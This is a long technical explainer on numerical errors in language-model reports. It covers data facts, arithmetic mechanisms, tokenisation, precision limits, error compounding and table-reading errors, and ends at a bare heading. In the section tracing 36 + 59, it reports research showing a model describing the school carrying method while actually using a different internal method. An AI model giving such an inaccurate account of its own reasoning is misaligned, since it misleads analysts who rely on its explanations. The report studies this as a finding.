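# Reducing numerical errors in text by language models with pre-computed data facts

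## How a figure gets from a table into a sentence

Data-to-text generation means producing prose from structured data, such as a table of sales or a database of patient records. Companies need it for annual reports and public health agencies for bulletins, and programmers have built software for it since at least the early 1980s. Language models now do more and more of this work. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes by predicting the next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once.

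Language models sometimes put wrong figures in their reports. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) describes models that cite the right dataset but give a wrong value from it. For instance, a model might put the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 at 6%, when the World Bank's published figure is 5.7%. One remedy is to have ordinary code compute the statistics and pass them to the model as short finished statements, called data facts, which the model only has to put into prose. This addresses arithmetic errors, but some wrong figures come from careless copying or from putting a correct number in the wrong place, and a model can make those mistakes with data facts too.

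### A shop with four quarters

Suppose a shop has these sales for 2025:

| Quarter | Sales (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|
| First | 412 |
| Second | 389 |
| Third | 455 |
| Fourth | 431 |

A manager who wants a short report will probably want some figures that are in the table and some that are not. A writer can copy the third quarter's 455 from the table. The total for the year (1,687), the quarterly mean (421.75) and the percentage rise from the second quarter to the third are derived figures, which a person or a program has to calculate. The rise, for example, is (455 − 389) / 389, or 17.0%.

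The usual way to get the report from a language model is raw-table prompting. A prompt is the text that a user gives the model, and here it contains the table itself:

> These are a shop's sales for 2025, in thousands of dollars. First quarter: 412. Second quarter: 389. Third quarter: 455. Fourth quarter: 431. Write two sentences about the year.

To write "17.0%" in the answer, the model has to choose to compare the second and third quarters, find both cells, subtract, divide by the earlier value, round, and attach the result to the right quarters with the word "rose". Unless its developers have connected it to a calculator or let it run code, the model predicts the digits of the answer the same way it predicts words, so it can get even simple sums wrong.

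A data-fact prompt for the same report contains the results:

> A shop's sales in 2025 totaled $1,687 thousand. Mean quarterly sales were $421.75 thousand. Sales rose 17.0% from the second quarter ($389 thousand) to the third ($455 thousand). Write two sentences about the year, using only these figures.

A spreadsheet formula or a database query has already done the arithmetic. Both are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same result. The model still has to choose which of the pre-computed facts to use, copy the numbers and write the sentences.

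The data-fact prompt no longer contains the fourth quarter's 431, so a manager who asks about that quarter will get no answer or a made-up one. In *TableRouter*, Bolourani, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a system that answers questions about long tables. Because a computed summary can erase the link between a row and its value, the system supplies computed statistics for questions about averages or totals and original rows for questions that only require looking up a value.

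### What a data fact contains

In this report, a data fact is a complete statement that code has computed from the data, with its value, unit, subject and period. In "sales rose 17.0% from the second quarter of 2025 to the third", the value is 17.0, the unit is per cent, the subject is the shop's sales and the period is from the second quarter to the third. If a part is missing, the model has to supply it. Given only "17.0" in a prompt, the model could report it as a percentage or as thousands of dollars, and for any quarter.

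The term comes from research on charts and visual data stories, which are sequences of captioned charts that make a point together. Chen, Yang and Ribarsky distinguished facts from insights in *Toward Effective Insight Management in Visual Analytics Systems*. A fact is a pattern, relationship or anomaly that an analyst extracts from the data, and it becomes an insight only when the analyst weighs it against what they already know. To test their categories of fact, they collected 215 examples from comments on Many Eyes, a public website for making and discussing charts, and found that more than a quarter were trends.

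*Augmenting Visualizations with Interactive Data Facts to Facilitate Interpretation and Communication* (Srinivasan, Drucker and colleagues, 2018) defines a data fact as a textual description of the result of statistical functions applied to a chart's data. Its charting tool, Voder, lists these facts as sentences beside the chart. The paper uses the term "data fact" partly because researchers could not agree on what "insight" meant. *DataShot* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) sorts the contents of 245 fact sheets, the one-page infographics common in news and marketing, into eleven types such as value, proportion, difference and rank. Its program computes facts of these types from a table and lays them out on a page.

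Shi, Xu and colleagues (2020) give the most explicit account of a fact's parts in *Calliope*, a system that turns a spreadsheet into a visual story. Calliope records each fact's type, subspace (the filter that picks out the rows), breakdown (how to group those rows), measure (the column to calculate with) and focus (the items that deserve attention). Many facts also have a derived value. For the shop, one fact would have the type "difference", the subspace 2025, the breakdown by quarter, total sales as the measure, the second and third quarters as the focus, and 66 as the derived value.

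Each type of data fact in Calliope has its own sentence template. The template for a difference has slots for the two items and the gap between them, but only the sign of the gap can show which item is larger. This is harmless beside a bar chart, because the reader can see which bar is taller. In a prompt, the model has to work out the direction, so a data fact for written reports is safer if it already includes a word like "rose".

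Templates also produce awkward sentences. *FactFlow* (Vu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives "receipts_in_billions of France is 35.96" as an example from older systems. It uses a chain of language models to write the text instead, and gives them column statistics and a few sample rows rather than the whole table. *DataWeaver* (Fu, Bromley and Setlur, 2025) ties longer narratives to data facts, a term previously used for captions.

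### Six ways to get the sentence wrong

The shop's table is small enough to show each common error in a single sentence.

| Error | Wrong sentence | What the data support |
|---|---|---|
| Miscopied cell | "Second-quarter sales were $398 thousand." | 389. Two digits have changed places. |
| Skipped row | "Sales for the year came to $1,298 thousand." | 1,687. The sum leaves out the second quarter. |
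| Wrong calculation | "Sales rose 14.5% from the second quarter to the third." | 17.0%. Dividing 66 by 455, instead of by 389, gives 14.5%. |
| Right number, wrong place | "Sales peaked in the fourth quarter at $455 thousand." | 455 belongs to the third quarter. "$455 million" would be the same kind of error, with the unit at fault. |
| Reversed direction | "Sales fell 17.0% from the second quarter to the third." | They rose. |
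| Invented figure | "Online orders made up 38% of sales." | The table has no data on online orders. |

Computing the figures first deals directly with 1,298 and 14.5%, provided the query is the right one. A correct calculation can still be irrelevant to the report. Vu and colleagues point out, for example, that automatic fact generators may add up the GDP of different countries when the useful figure is tourism's share of each country's economy.

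The other errors can still occur after the change of prompt. A model that has "sales rose 17.0%" in front of it can still copy the number as 17.9, assign it to the fourth quarter or write "fell". Experiments have to measure how often this happens, but real reports contain all these errors. *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (Cao, Raman and colleagues, 2024) examined summaries of US companies' annual filings written by Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4. One summary gave a company $600 million in unsecured term loans, while the filing listed loans of $300 million and $250 million. Another reported a net income of $39 million that had no source in the filing.

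The most frequent error in all three models' summaries was a number from the filing used in the wrong context. Cao and colleagues give the example of $75 million of profit reported as $75 million of debt. They checked summaries of only 20 filings per model, and the models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. This error still matters because a program that searches the source for the printed number will find it and miss the error.

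Invented claims have a different cause. *ConDABench* (2025), a test of language models on data analysis, attributes them to models' tendency to fill in missing information. The training text is full of confident factual statements, and a model produces similar ones whether or not the data contain the trend or result they describe.

A sentence can also mislead when every number in it is correct. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of reports on medical statistics, counts overstatement as an error, along with altered numbers and reversed directions. "Sales surged to a record 455 in the third quarter" would be an overstatement for the shop. The 455 is correct, but the table covers only one year, so it can't show that 455 is a record.

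### Choosing, wording and the history of the split

Early report generators chose content separately from wording. *Document Automation Architectures and Technologies* (2021) describes the classical design as three modules. Content determination picks the messages, microplanning picks the words and decides which messages share a sentence, and surface realisation produces the grammatical text. For the shop, these modules would select the 17.0% rise, decide to mention it together with the annual total, and then print the sentence. *Plan-then-Generate* (2021) traces the division between planning and wording to work by Karen Kukich in 1983 and Kathleen McKeown in 1992. Researchers later trained a single neural network on pairs of records and texts, so that it learned selection and phrasing together. *EpiNarrate* (Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues, 2026) lists biographies from Wikipedia's information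 boxes, basketball reports from box scores, and descriptions of highlighted table cells as typical material.

Merging the steps into one network did not clearly improve the texts. *Neural data-to-text generation* (2019) compared a neural pipeline of separate modules with an end-to-end network, using the same two learning techniques for both, and the pipeline produced better texts. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (2024) found the same across several such comparisons, with gains in fluency and in fidelity to the data. Datta and colleagues add that these systems handled small flat tables, which are very different from the projections that public health agencies publish. Raw-table prompting then merged the steps again and also left the arithmetic to the model. Data facts split the work again, this time into computing and wording, and the content can be chosen in either step.

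### Four jobs, and who does them

Writing a report from a table involves choosing what to say, computing it, wording it and checking it. When a model is given only the raw table, it does the first three tasks and usually leaves the checking to the reader. Systems that use computed results divide the work in different ways. *Satyrn* (Sterbentz, Barrie and colleagues, 2024), for example, fixes the contents in advance with blueprints, which list the analyses that a type of report requires. A blueprint for comparing two periods always produces the same comparisons, whichever model writes the text.

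| System | Who chooses | Who computes | Who words it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-table prompting | The model | The model | The model |
| TableRouter, by Bolourani and colleagues | The user, by asking a question; fixed rules then pick the evidence | Code | The model |
| Satyrn, by Sterbentz and colleagues | A blueprint | Code | The model, from templated statements |
| EpiNarrate, by Datta and colleagues | Code ranks the findings, and the model keeps two or three | Code, after a model has organised the scenarios | The model |
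| Claim-locked reporting, by Fan and colleagues | Fixed rules | An earlier statistical analysis | Code prints the numbers, and the model writes the linking sentences |

Choosing is the hardest of the four to hand over to code, because the code needs a formula for what is interesting, and formulas disagree. DataShot scores each fact as

score = 0.6 × significance + 0.2 × focus + 0.2 × context

where significance measures how striking the pattern is. Focus is the share of the table's records that the fact singles out, and context is the share that it covers. Calliope multiplies significance by −log₂ P, where P is the probability of arriving at the fact by picking its parts at random. Now take two statements about the shop, one that singles out a single quarter and one that singles out two. Their shares are 1/4 and 1/2, so DataShot's focus term favours the statement about two quarters. In Calliope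 the same shares contribute 2 bits and 1 bit, which favours the statement about one. Either program could produce an accurate report, and the two reports might have different subjects.

If the model chooses what to include instead, the contents can vary from run to run. Fan and colleagues describe reports on the same results in which one includes a finding that another omits. For the shop, one run might lead with the 17.0% rise and the next with the mean, and neither would contain an error.

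A model can also write a program to do the computing, as it does with Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that Satyrn's developers used for comparison. The program will add correctly, but the model may have written it to add the wrong numbers. If it sums only three of the shop's four quarters, for example, it returns 1,298 instead of the full-year total. Sterbentz and colleagues object to this arrangement because they consider a model's decisions about when to run code and which queries to write too unreliable for a report whose contents should be settled in advance.

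Many systems neglect the last job, checking. *DataNarrative* (Islam, Laskar and colleagues, 2024) gives the first three jobs to one model and the checking to a second. In its published example, the first model put Covid-19 deaths in Republican districts at 5.5, and the second caught the mistake, so the revised text had 6.5. But a second language model can misread a table too. Proof-Carrying Numbers uses a program for the checking instead. This requires binding, which means linking each number in the text to the stored value it came from, so that the program can compare the two. The comparison would catch 398 written in place of 389, but it would miss the error in "sales fell 17.0%" when sales rose, unless the stored record included the direction and the program checked the verb.

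## How language models do arithmetic, and where it fails

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and they predict digits the same way they predict words. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that combine and transform them. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Any ability the network has to add comes from training, where adding helped it predict text that contained sums, rather than from a routine that a programmer wrote.

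### Splitting numbers into tokens

The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, determines how a number is split before it reaches the network. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists the main schemes. Alibaba's Qwen models and early versions of Meta's Llama give every digit its own token. Newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open models have a token for each number of one, two or three digits.

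GPT-5's tokeniser also splits numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. The shop's 412 is a single token, but its annual total, typed as 1687, becomes "168" and "7". To add 431 to 1687, the model has to combine a token that stands for 431 units with one that stands for 168 tens. People avoid this on paper by lining up the columns from the right.

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of how leading models add two numbers, found many answers that looked like sums with misaligned columns. Shifting the second number by one place, for example, turns 1687 + 431 into 1687 + 4310, which gives 5997. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted by three places, the length of a full token, and Gemini 2.5 Pro by one. GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, which its tokeniser splits with no digits left over. Models that use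 single-digit tokens made more alignment errors overall, so such tokens do not solve the problem.

Writing numbers with commas in the prompt can improve accuracy. *Tokenization counts* (2024) put a comma between every three digits, counting from the right, which forces the tokeniser to group the digits the way people do. With eight worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, but the result is still a reason for report software to send 1,687 rather than 1687.

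### Tracing 36 + 59

The most detailed account of how a commercial model adds numbers is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each is involved in many unrelated tasks, so the Anthropic researchers trained a more readable network to imitate the model. Its units, called features, respond to a narrower range of inputs, and a person can label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, the researchers graphed how the features influenced one another and the answer. To label the arithmetic features, they recorded how each responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

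For 36 + 59, the graph has two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path deals only with the last digits. A feature that works like an entry in an addition table activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates features for sums that end in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

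Neither path carries a one from the units to the tens, so the rough estimate has to be accurate enough to give the right tens digit. If the estimate had been 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which has the right last digit but is ten too small.

The researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer. Its answer described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens, but the graph showed a different method. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text but learned to add by a separate process. An analyst who asks a model to justify a figure in a report may therefore get a plausible method that the model did not use.

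The same addition-table feature was active in texts with no plus sign, including a small table of monthly revenue and costs. In one case the model had to predict the year in a journal citation. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959 and volume 36 appeared in 1995, so the last digit again comes from 6 + 9. When the researchers suppressed this feature and activated the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model uses the feature to compute the last digit, because the researchers intervened in the original model and the digit changed as the graph predicted.

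The evidence for the rest of the picture is weaker. The readable network imitates Claude imperfectly, so each graph is a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they present the successes. They traced the addition of two-digit numbers in one small model, Haiku. The answer probably fits in one token, since Bie and colleagues found strong evidence that a later Claude model uses tokens of up to three digits. If Haiku does too, it wrote 95 in one step and did not have to write the 9 before settling the 5, as a model must when an answer spans several tokens.

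### Carrying from the left

A person adding the shop's four quarterly figures starts with the units, but a model writes the total from the left, so the first digits it writes depend on carries from columns it has not yet written. In 412, 389, 455 and 431, the hundreds digits add up to 15, the tens digits to 17 and the units digits to 17. The tens and units together make 187, which carries 1 into the hundreds column, and the model needs to work out that carry before it can write the 6 in 1,687.

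Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that a model estimates this push as a continuous quantity, the carry potential Φ, and then rounds it down. For any column,

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. For the shop's hundreds column, Φ = 17/10 + 17/100 = 1.87, and rounding down gives the correct carry of 1. In their account the model's estimate also contains random noise, with a standard deviation σ of about 0.05. The model writes a wrong digit when the noise pushes the estimate across a whole number.

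With Φ at 1.87, the noise has to exceed 0.13, or 2.6 standard deviations, to push it past 2. This happens about 0.5% of the time, and the total would then come out as 1,787. If first-quarter sales had been 425, the true total would be 1,700 and Φ exactly 2.00, and the formula would give an even chance of a 6 in place of the 7. The value of σ comes from much longer sums, so these chances only illustrate the mechanism, but they show why two sums of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

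Wen and colleagues tested the account on Qwen3-4B, a small model with single-digit tokens, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Digits were most often off by one where Φ was close to a whole number and least often where it was halfway between two. The formula fitted this pattern well, with an R² of 0.80. They also trained simple classifiers to read the column sum and the carry from the model's internal vectors, and used these readings to correct its output. With both readings, 86.7% of digits were right. Replacing the carry reading with the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. So the model usually had the column sums right but was less reliable on the carries.

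Larger models make the same kind of mistake. Bie and colleagues call a carry "close" when the column to the right adds up to 9 or 10, because a difference of one can change whether that column carries. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close-carry errors. Close-carry errors and misaligned columns together accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

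Multiplication is harder than addition because the number of partial products grows with the square of the number of digits, while the number of carries in addition grows in proportion to the number of digits. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes sixteen one-digit products, and the model has to keep the partial results for later digits. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes networks of two to twelve layers that got under 1% of four-digit multiplications right after standard training. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small models 16,991 multiplications and found that Wen's account of noisy carries did not fit the errors. In small Qwen models, wrong digits near the right-hand end usually matched the correct digit in being odd or even, and wrong digits further left tended to be off by one.

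Reports also need subtraction to calculate changes and division to calculate percentages. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes division as the hardest of the four operations and notes that models often lose the minus sign when they subtract a larger number from a smaller one. The shop's sales went from 412 in the first quarter to 389 in the second, a change of −23, which a model that drops the sign would report as an increase of 23.

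A model can avoid much of the trouble with carries by writing out its working before the answer, as reasoning models do. Once it has written "units: 17, write 7, carry 1", it can copy the carry from the text instead of estimating it. But writing out the working adds steps, and each one can go wrong.

### How precisely the network holds its numbers

Each entry in a model's vectors takes up a fixed number of bits in memory. Developers often train and run models with 16 bits per entry and then compress them to 8 or 4 bits to make them cheaper to run. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. This limited precision is separate from the noise that Wen and colleagues estimate from the model's behaviour.

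Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, proved how this precision affects the size of network needed for arithmetic. They consider transformers with a fixed number of layers that write the answer straight after the question, in tokens of a few digits each. Under low precision, the number of bits per entry stays constant regardless of problem length. Under what they call standard precision, it may grow with the logarithm of the input length, and they take 32 bits as the practical equivalent. The table gives the network size needed for numbers of n digits.

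| Task | Low precision | Standard precision |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | Grows with n² | Constant |
| Add a list of numbers | Grows faster than any polynomial | Constant |
| Multiply two numbers | Grows faster than any polynomial | Grows with n² |

The central result is about adding lists of numbers. It is the relevant one for reports because a total for the year is a sum over a list. For any polynomial f, there is some number of digits n and some list length k for which no low-precision network with vectors shorter than f(n, k) always adds correctly.

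The proof uses the theory of logic circuits. A low-precision transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can compute only what a class of simple circuits called AC⁰ can compute. In 1987 mathematicians proved that such circuits cannot tell whether most of the bits in a long string are ones. A network that could add long lists could answer that question by adding up the bits, so a network limited to AC⁰ cannot add long lists. Intuitively, a neuron with only a few bits cannot store a running total.

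The theorem concerns problems that grow without limit, so it does not imply that a compressed model will fail on four quarterly sales figures. The result in the favourable column proves only that a suitable network exists. Training may not find that network, so a model running at 32 bits may still add incorrectly. Bie and colleagues likewise report that the models they tested had not learned a reliable method of addition, although a transformer can in principle add exactly.

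Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch. Precision made little difference when these networks added two numbers, and accuracy stayed above 94% up to 32 digits. When they added three binary numbers, the 16-bit networks got much worse between 7 and 10 digits, while the 32-bit networks remained accurate. The researchers then compressed Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, from 16 bits to 4. Its accuracy at adding three numbers fell by nearly 20% as the numbers got longer. The same model can therefore give different totals when run at different precisions.

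### How errors compound

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets n steps right with probability

pⁿ

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting all 50 steps right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The steps can be the columns of one long sum or the separate figures in a report. At the same accuracy, about 18% of reports with twenty derived figures contain at least one error. An error in a chain of calculations is worse, because every later result depends on it.

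The chance of a perfect run falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues more generally that a small gain in single-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. It also warns that the formula assumes a constant p, while a real model's accuracy changes and it corrects some of its mistakes.

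The independence assumption sometimes holds well enough. Bie and colleagues selected additions with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and fitted a single error rate for each model. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the position of the first carry error closely matched the prediction for independent errors. Several other models did better than predicted on the last close carry, near the right-hand end.

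A constant per-step accuracy p fits longer procedures less well. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models written procedures of 5 to 95 simple operations, in which each step used results from earlier ones. The models ranged from 1.5 billion parameters to 1.1 trillion (Kimi-K2.5). Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95, whereas a p that gives 63% after 5 steps would give about 0.02% after 95. The gap arises partly because the average mixes strong and weak models, and partly because many failures were skipped steps or missing final answers rather than arithmetic errors. Making steps depend on results from up to seven steps back lowered accuracy by about another 24 percentage points.

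In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that errors concentrate at a few decisive tokens, so n in the formula should count only those. In a sales report, most of the risk is in the digits. The paper also finds that a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next, so a majority vote among several attempts recovers much of the lost accuracy.

Checking changes the formula too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a procedure that checks every step, keeps the first result to pass and tries again up to R times when the check rejects one. Let ρ be the chance that the check rejects an attempt, and α the share of accepted results that are wrong. The chance of getting N steps right is then at least

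[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

Their hypothetical example has 100 steps, a check that rejects half of all attempts, R = 12 and α = 0.0002. The chance of success is above 95.6%, and the task takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. More retries reduce ρᴿ but do not change α. If α is 1%, the guaranteed chance of success over 100 steps cannot exceed 37%, however many retries are allowed.

So the gain depends on how good the check is, and models are often poor at checking their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models frequently left errors in their own output uncorrected, although they corrected errors in text from elsewhere. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake prompted many of them to correct it, which suggests that they already had the ability but did not use it by default.

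Another option is to repeat each step. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a 196-step run of MD5, a standard function that turns any input into a short fingerprint. A single wrong digit ruins the result, so if each step is right 99% of the time, the simple formula gives a 14% chance that the whole run is correct. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable by sampling every basic operation several times and relying on agreement among the answers. But repetition cannot help when a model never gets the right answer. Liu and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model arithmetic problems in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. On three-digit additions, it was right 8% of the time at the first attempt, and within 32 attempts it had solved 98% of the problems at least once. It solved none of the multiplications of seven or more digits.

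### How long a sum models can now do

In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts*, computer scientist Yuntian Deng said that GPT-4o struggled to multiply four-digit numbers and that its successor o1 struggled beyond nine digits. Both models have since been superseded, as have most of those in later tests. Bie and colleagues tested models mostly from 2025, giving each one 100 additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asking for only the answer. Most models made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits, and accuracy fell further as the numbers got longer.

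*Beyond Accuracy* (April 2026) found that leading models solved more than half of multiplication problems with up to eight digits. Smaller models' accuracy dropped sharply at four digits, and every model failed at fifteen. The models could add large numbers, but the size of the numbers caused their failures in multiplication.

By June 2026 the best models had gone further. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test since updated, the programmer sanand0 (2025) asked models to multiply seven pairs of numbers, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32. No model had solved the nine-digit problem in May 2025, but the comparison is unreliable because JavaScript had rounded the expected answer, so a model with the exact product could have been marked wrong. The test also has only one problem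 of each size, and the nine-digit problem uses such memorable numbers that its answer may well appear in training text.

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that eight open reasoning models, the smallest with only 1.5 billion parameters, solved every decimal addition of up to ten digits at least once in 32 attempts. This result does not show how often the first answer is right, which is what matters to someone who asks for a report once.

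The shop's sums have three or four digits, well within the range that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 handled without a mistake. In a real report, the model also has to do many calculations and find the right cells for each column total. With a calculator, the model no longer has to do the sums itself. Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, and it was the only system they tested whose accuracy stayed close to 100% as the numbers grew. It still made some errors because it did not run the code or miscopied the computed answer.

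## What goes wrong when a model reads a table

A calculator adds whatever numbers the model gives it, so the model still has to find all four quarterly figures and copy them correctly to get the shop's annual total right. That is easy with four rows, but a real table may have hundreds of rows and several columns of similar figures, and models then make reading errors that a calculator can't correct.

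### Longer tables, worse answers

Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, asked five models seven kinds of question about sets of related tables, such as flight records with a list of airlines. The simplest task was to look up one value. Another was to pick the top entry, such as the horror film with the biggest budget. The rest were counting, adding up or averaging the rows that met a condition, working with the difference between two columns, and calculating a correlation. The researchers cut the same tables to five lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. This is how often each model calculated an average correctly:

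| Model | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2% | 35.7% | 16.3% | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.3% | 23.2% | 9.1% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.8% | 35.9% | 11.3% | 7.0% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 54.3% | 25.9% | 7.6% | 9.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.5% | 39.9% | 32.8% | 17.7% | 15.2% |

In Wolff and Hulsebos's tests of GPT-4o-mini, longer tables did the most harm to calculations that draw on many rows. The model's accuracy on counts, sums and averages more than halved between the shortest and longest tables. Wolff and Hulsebos describe it as steady on most tasks, which is true of its lookups, top selections and subtractions. Its lookup accuracy even rose, from 42% at 1,000 tokens to 64% at 8,000.

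The models answered in their own words, and a larger Qwen model compared each answer with the correct one. On answers that people had checked, this judge recognised 95.8% of the correct ones and 99.2% of the incorrect ones. An earlier version of the test was multiple-choice, and on the longest tables Qwen2.5 scored about 30 points higher on averages and 60 points higher on subtraction in that format. The lower scores are the relevant ones for report writing, which offers no list of options.

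All five models are old, and four of them have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on versions of the same tables from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens long. The tables contained deliberately planted faults, such as missing values and impossible entries. Without code, accuracy fell to nearly zero by 16,000 tokens. At equal token counts, the models did better on wide tables with few rows than on narrow tables with many.

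This may be because the models tended to work through the table row by row in their written reasoning, so each extra row added another chance of error.

When Gu and colleagues let the models run Python code, table size made little difference. On error-free tables of about 8,000 tokens, code raised GPT-4.1's score from 17% to 98% and o4-mini's from 83% to 100%. But code protected much less against bad data. When some rows contradicted themselves, for instance with a journey that ended before it began, o4-mini scored only 41% even with code.

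Duplicate rows cause similar trouble. When Wolff and Hulsebos copied some rows at random, Llama's accuracy on sums at 2,000 tokens fell from 41% to 20%, and it mentioned the duplicates in only 27% of its answers. A database query also counts a duplicated row twice unless it is written to remove duplicates, so the reliability of data facts depends on how well the data was cleaned first.

### Data referencing errors

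Models also misread short tables. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, call these failures data referencing errors and divide them into two types. An incorrect citation means that the model gives a value that does not match the table, confuses two rows or columns, or makes up an entry. For example, one model read an entry from a column of organisations as the name of an award. Omitted information means that the model leaves out part of the table that the task requires. For example, one model listed every row except the one for October 23. For the shop, writing 398 for 389 would be an incorrect citation, and leaving the second quarter out of the total would be an omission. A wrong sum of correctly copied figures belongs to neither type.

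To measure how often this happens, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 check each response against the table, ignoring errors of arithmetic or logic. Long responses are hard to check all at once, so they split each one wherever the model had written "Wait" and had Sonnet check one piece at a time. They also gave Sonnet the correct answer, because it could miss misreadings without it. In one case, a model misread the Soviet Union's seven gold medals as silver, and Sonnet caught the mistake only when given the correct answer. Three annotators reviewed 100 of Sonnet's judgments and found 92.67% of them correct on average.

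The data referencing error rate is the share of responses with at least one such error. These are some of the results on WTQ, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia tables:

| Model | Correct final answers | Responses with a data referencing error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.76% | 35.52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.14% | 14.04% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.32% | 17.56% |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 76.10% | 19.29% |
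| Llama 4 Scout | 55.71% | 46.48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.38% | 5.71% |

Table-R1-Zero-7B is Qwen2.5-7B with extra training on table questions. The training raised the model's accuracy by more than 30 points, but the model misread tables slightly more often than before.

The judge's mistakes matter most for the lowest error rates. If it wrongly flagged 3% of error-free responses, that would account for about half of gpt-oss-20b's 5.71% rate. The gap between that rate and Llama 4 Scout's 46.48% is too wide for such mistakes to explain.

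When the researchers told Qwen3-8B to use only the table, omit and invent nothing, and match every cited value exactly, its error rate on WTQ fell only from 14.04% to 12.50%. Changing the table's format did not solve the problem either, with error rates of 14.04% for JSON, 14.34% for Markdown and 17.54% for comma-separated values. The error rate was higher on other tasks, at 33.57% on FinQA, a set of questions about company reports, and 18.45% when the model had to write a description of a table.

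Tests that score only the final answer miss many of these errors. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to decide whether one method's score beat another's. It misquoted the lower score as 0.704 instead of 0.714, but its verdict was still right because the higher score was 0.763. The mistake wouldn't affect a quiz score, but a report comparing the two methods would probably print both numbers, including the wrong one. On WTQ, 46.89% of Qwen3-8B's responses with a data referencing error still reached the correct answer, and these made up about 6.6% of all its responses.

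Recounting does not always correct a mistake. Asked to count the first places in a table of 20 cycling results, Qwen3-8B listed only 19 rows and answered 16 instead of 17. It then recounted several times and left out the same row each time. Yang and colleagues observe that after a first mistake, a model tends to rely on its own earlier text rather than go back to the table.

Having a second model check the output worked better. The researchers used Sonnet as the critic, and whenever it found a data referencing error in a piece of a response, the first model rewrote that piece, up to eight times. Final-answer accuracy rose most for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, from 54.77% to 66.73%, while Qwen3-8B on WTQ improved only from 77.14% to 78.94%. These figures are close to the best case because the critic could see the correct answer, which is not available when a model writes a report.

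Yang and colleagues therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter critic that works without the answer. With its help, the share of Qwen3-8B's responses on WTQ that contained a misreading fell from 14.04% to 10.08%, and the distilled model's share fell from 46.04% to 30.59%. Because the same model often gets a piece right on a later attempt, they conclude that most of these errors are avoidable lapses.

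### Which kinds of reasoning fail most

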